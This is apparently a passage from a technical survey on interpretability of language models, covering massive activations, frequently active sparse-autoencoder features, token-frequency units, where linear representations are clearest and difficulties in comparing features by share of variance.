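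Massive activations are useful to the model even though they are a by-product. Attention heads have to put their attention somewhere, and many put it on the first token when no other token is relevant. Massive activations give that token a nearly constant representation, which makes it easy for the heads to find. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped Llama 3 8B from creating massive activations on the first token, the heads no longer concentrated on it. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), setting even the largest few to zero makes a trained model collapse. The models with other normalization still concentrated attention on the first token, so they had learned another way to do this.

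It's less clear which changes to the architecture are enough to prevent massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which they didn't form once the model had explicit bias parameters for attention. But in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for stable information, and massive activations formed inside it.

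### Features that are active on most tokens

Sparse autoencoders usually learn some features that are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense features were artifacts of training the autoencoder, they removed the features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, so the original ones seem to reflect something in the model.

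Some of these features are easy by most measures. They track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, or whether it's a content word such as a noun or verb. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the three most active features in GPT-2 small track position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies attention heads in which position explains 90–99% of the variance of the output. Removing the position signal from those heads raised the model's prediction error 38 times as much as control removals did, which indicates that the model uses this information. The 90–99% range applies only to the heads' output, not to the whole hidden state.

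Other features in Gemma are less clearly easy. At the end of the network, some promote every word that starts with a particular letter, which requires a prediction about the next word. In the middle layers, some seem to track whichever idea is under discussion. One pair switched between "casino facts" and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the activity along such directions, a language model could usually match the resulting text to the ideas from the same context. It found 2–5% of cases unclear, compared with 53–80% when it had to match the text to examples from other contexts.

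A third group of features has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them are still useful because they adjust how confident the prediction is, by changing the length of the hidden state before the final normalization. These features depend on a particular architecture.

A feature can be active on many tokens and still account for little of the variance. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that one pair of opposite features, which they couldn't readily interpret, reconstructs most of the first principal component. The other frequently active features lay mostly outside the top five components. The team also explained fewer than half of the features active on more than 10% of tokens. The study therefore shows that easy features are common among the most active ones, but not that they account for most of the variance.

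### Token frequency

Token frequency is the best candidate for an easy feature that stands out for reasons beyond the architecture. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer units whose activity is extreme on at least half of the inputs. Eight language models had between 4 and 38 such units, out of several thousand.

In most of the models, these units favour common words. A model can predict "the" without reading the text and will sometimes be right. Together, "the" and "a" were the correct answer 7.5% of the time in the researchers' data. When the researchers switched off all but 36 of the 5,120 last-layer units in Pythia-12b, the model still got 4.7% of predictions right, and it predicted "the" for about 30% of inputs. Switching off only those 36 units lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict a wider range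 of words. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, however, switching off the corresponding units had almost no effect on accuracy. Stable-12b also behaved differently from the rest.

This is good evidence that most of these models use unusually large activations for a simple rule. But Macocco and colleagues selected units by the size of their activations rather than their variance. Many of the selected units do vary with the frequency of the predicted word, though the researchers report correlations, not shares of variance.

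Frequency also stands out in the vectors that represent individual words before the model combines them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that the top few principal components of word vectors encode how common a word is more than what it means. This may be a side effect of training. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), training pushes rare words in the same direction whatever their meaning, so they cluster together. Frequency could therefore take up a large share of the variance even if representing it didn't help the model.

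### Where linear representations are clearest

The mathematical arguments for linear representations in language models apply only to the last layer, which plays the same role as the perceptrons' penultimate layer. But Lee and colleagues find that in experiments, linear representations are usually clearest in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, linear classifiers for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The survey lists the lack of a full explanation as an open problem.

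The result also depends on how researchers define the feature. In a seven-layer model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99% at the fourth layer when trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that anyone making a claim about linear representation should specify the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether the claim is about what can be decoded or what the model uses.

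Massive activations take up most of the variance in the middle layers, so a feature can have a tiny share of the variance in the layers where it's easiest to decode. It's still easy to decode because the massive activations occur on only a few tokens, so they barely affect a classifier that reads the other tokens.

Massive activations make variance shares hard to compare between layers, because blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. Suppose the first token accounts for 97% of the total variance and a feature accounts for 10% of the rest. The feature's share of the total is 0.3% before the cancellation and 10% after it, even if its own activity doesn't change. This could look like the feature becoming more important near the output.

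### Obstacles to a controlled test

The same problem can occur within a single layer. Suppose the total variance is 100, with 50 from an easy feature and 5 from a hard one. Now add one unrelated unit with 49 times the original total:

Easy feature: 50 / (100 + 4,900) = 1%

Hard feature: 5 / (100 + 4,900) = 0.1%

The easy feature's share of the variance has fallen from 50% to 1%, although neither feature has changed. Its share is still ten times the hard feature's, but that ratio is harder to measure. With 1,000 validation inputs, the expected error from fitting chance relations is about −0.1%, enough to cancel the hard feature's 0.1% share.

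Explained variance, the standard score for autoencoders, has the same weakness. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models, but not in Qwen. Removing the first principal component works more generally, but could also remove the effect researchers want to measure, since the first component in the small perceptron was the easy feature. Researchers could also measure the hidden states after normalization, which is closer to the next block's input. All the vectors then have roughly the same length, so one token in 1,000 would contribute only about 0.1% of the variance if the others point in varied directions.

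A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a list of the features a language model computes. Lampinen and colleagues could measure the parity's share of the variance because they had chosen the parity. Autoencoders provide a partial list, but they can explain the variance well without recovering what the model learned. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), autoencoders explained about as much of the variance in an untrained Pythia-70m as in the trained one. Features such as those that track the current topic are even harder to list because their meaning changes from text to text.

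Features that researchers can name are usually correlated. Newlines often follow full stops, so a direction that tracks distance from one also tracks distance from the other. Common words are mostly short function words, so frequency is correlated with word class. Regressions on such features count some of the variance twice, and it's hard to find natural text in which they vary independently.

Features also differ in how often they help with prediction. Word frequency helps with nearly every prediction, whereas the name of a company's CEO helps with very few. Training therefore strengthens these two features unequally, regardless of their difficulty, and rarity further lowers a feature's share of the variance.

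Researchers have not agreed on how to measure which of two language features is harder, and different measures may give different answers. For example, the first letter of the next word looks hard when judged by the first layer where a linear classifier can read it, because the model can only represent the letter once it has some idea what the word will be. It looks easier when judged by the model size needed, because a much smaller model could often guess the letter from the previous word alone. Training time is another possible measure, but it also depends on how common a feature is.
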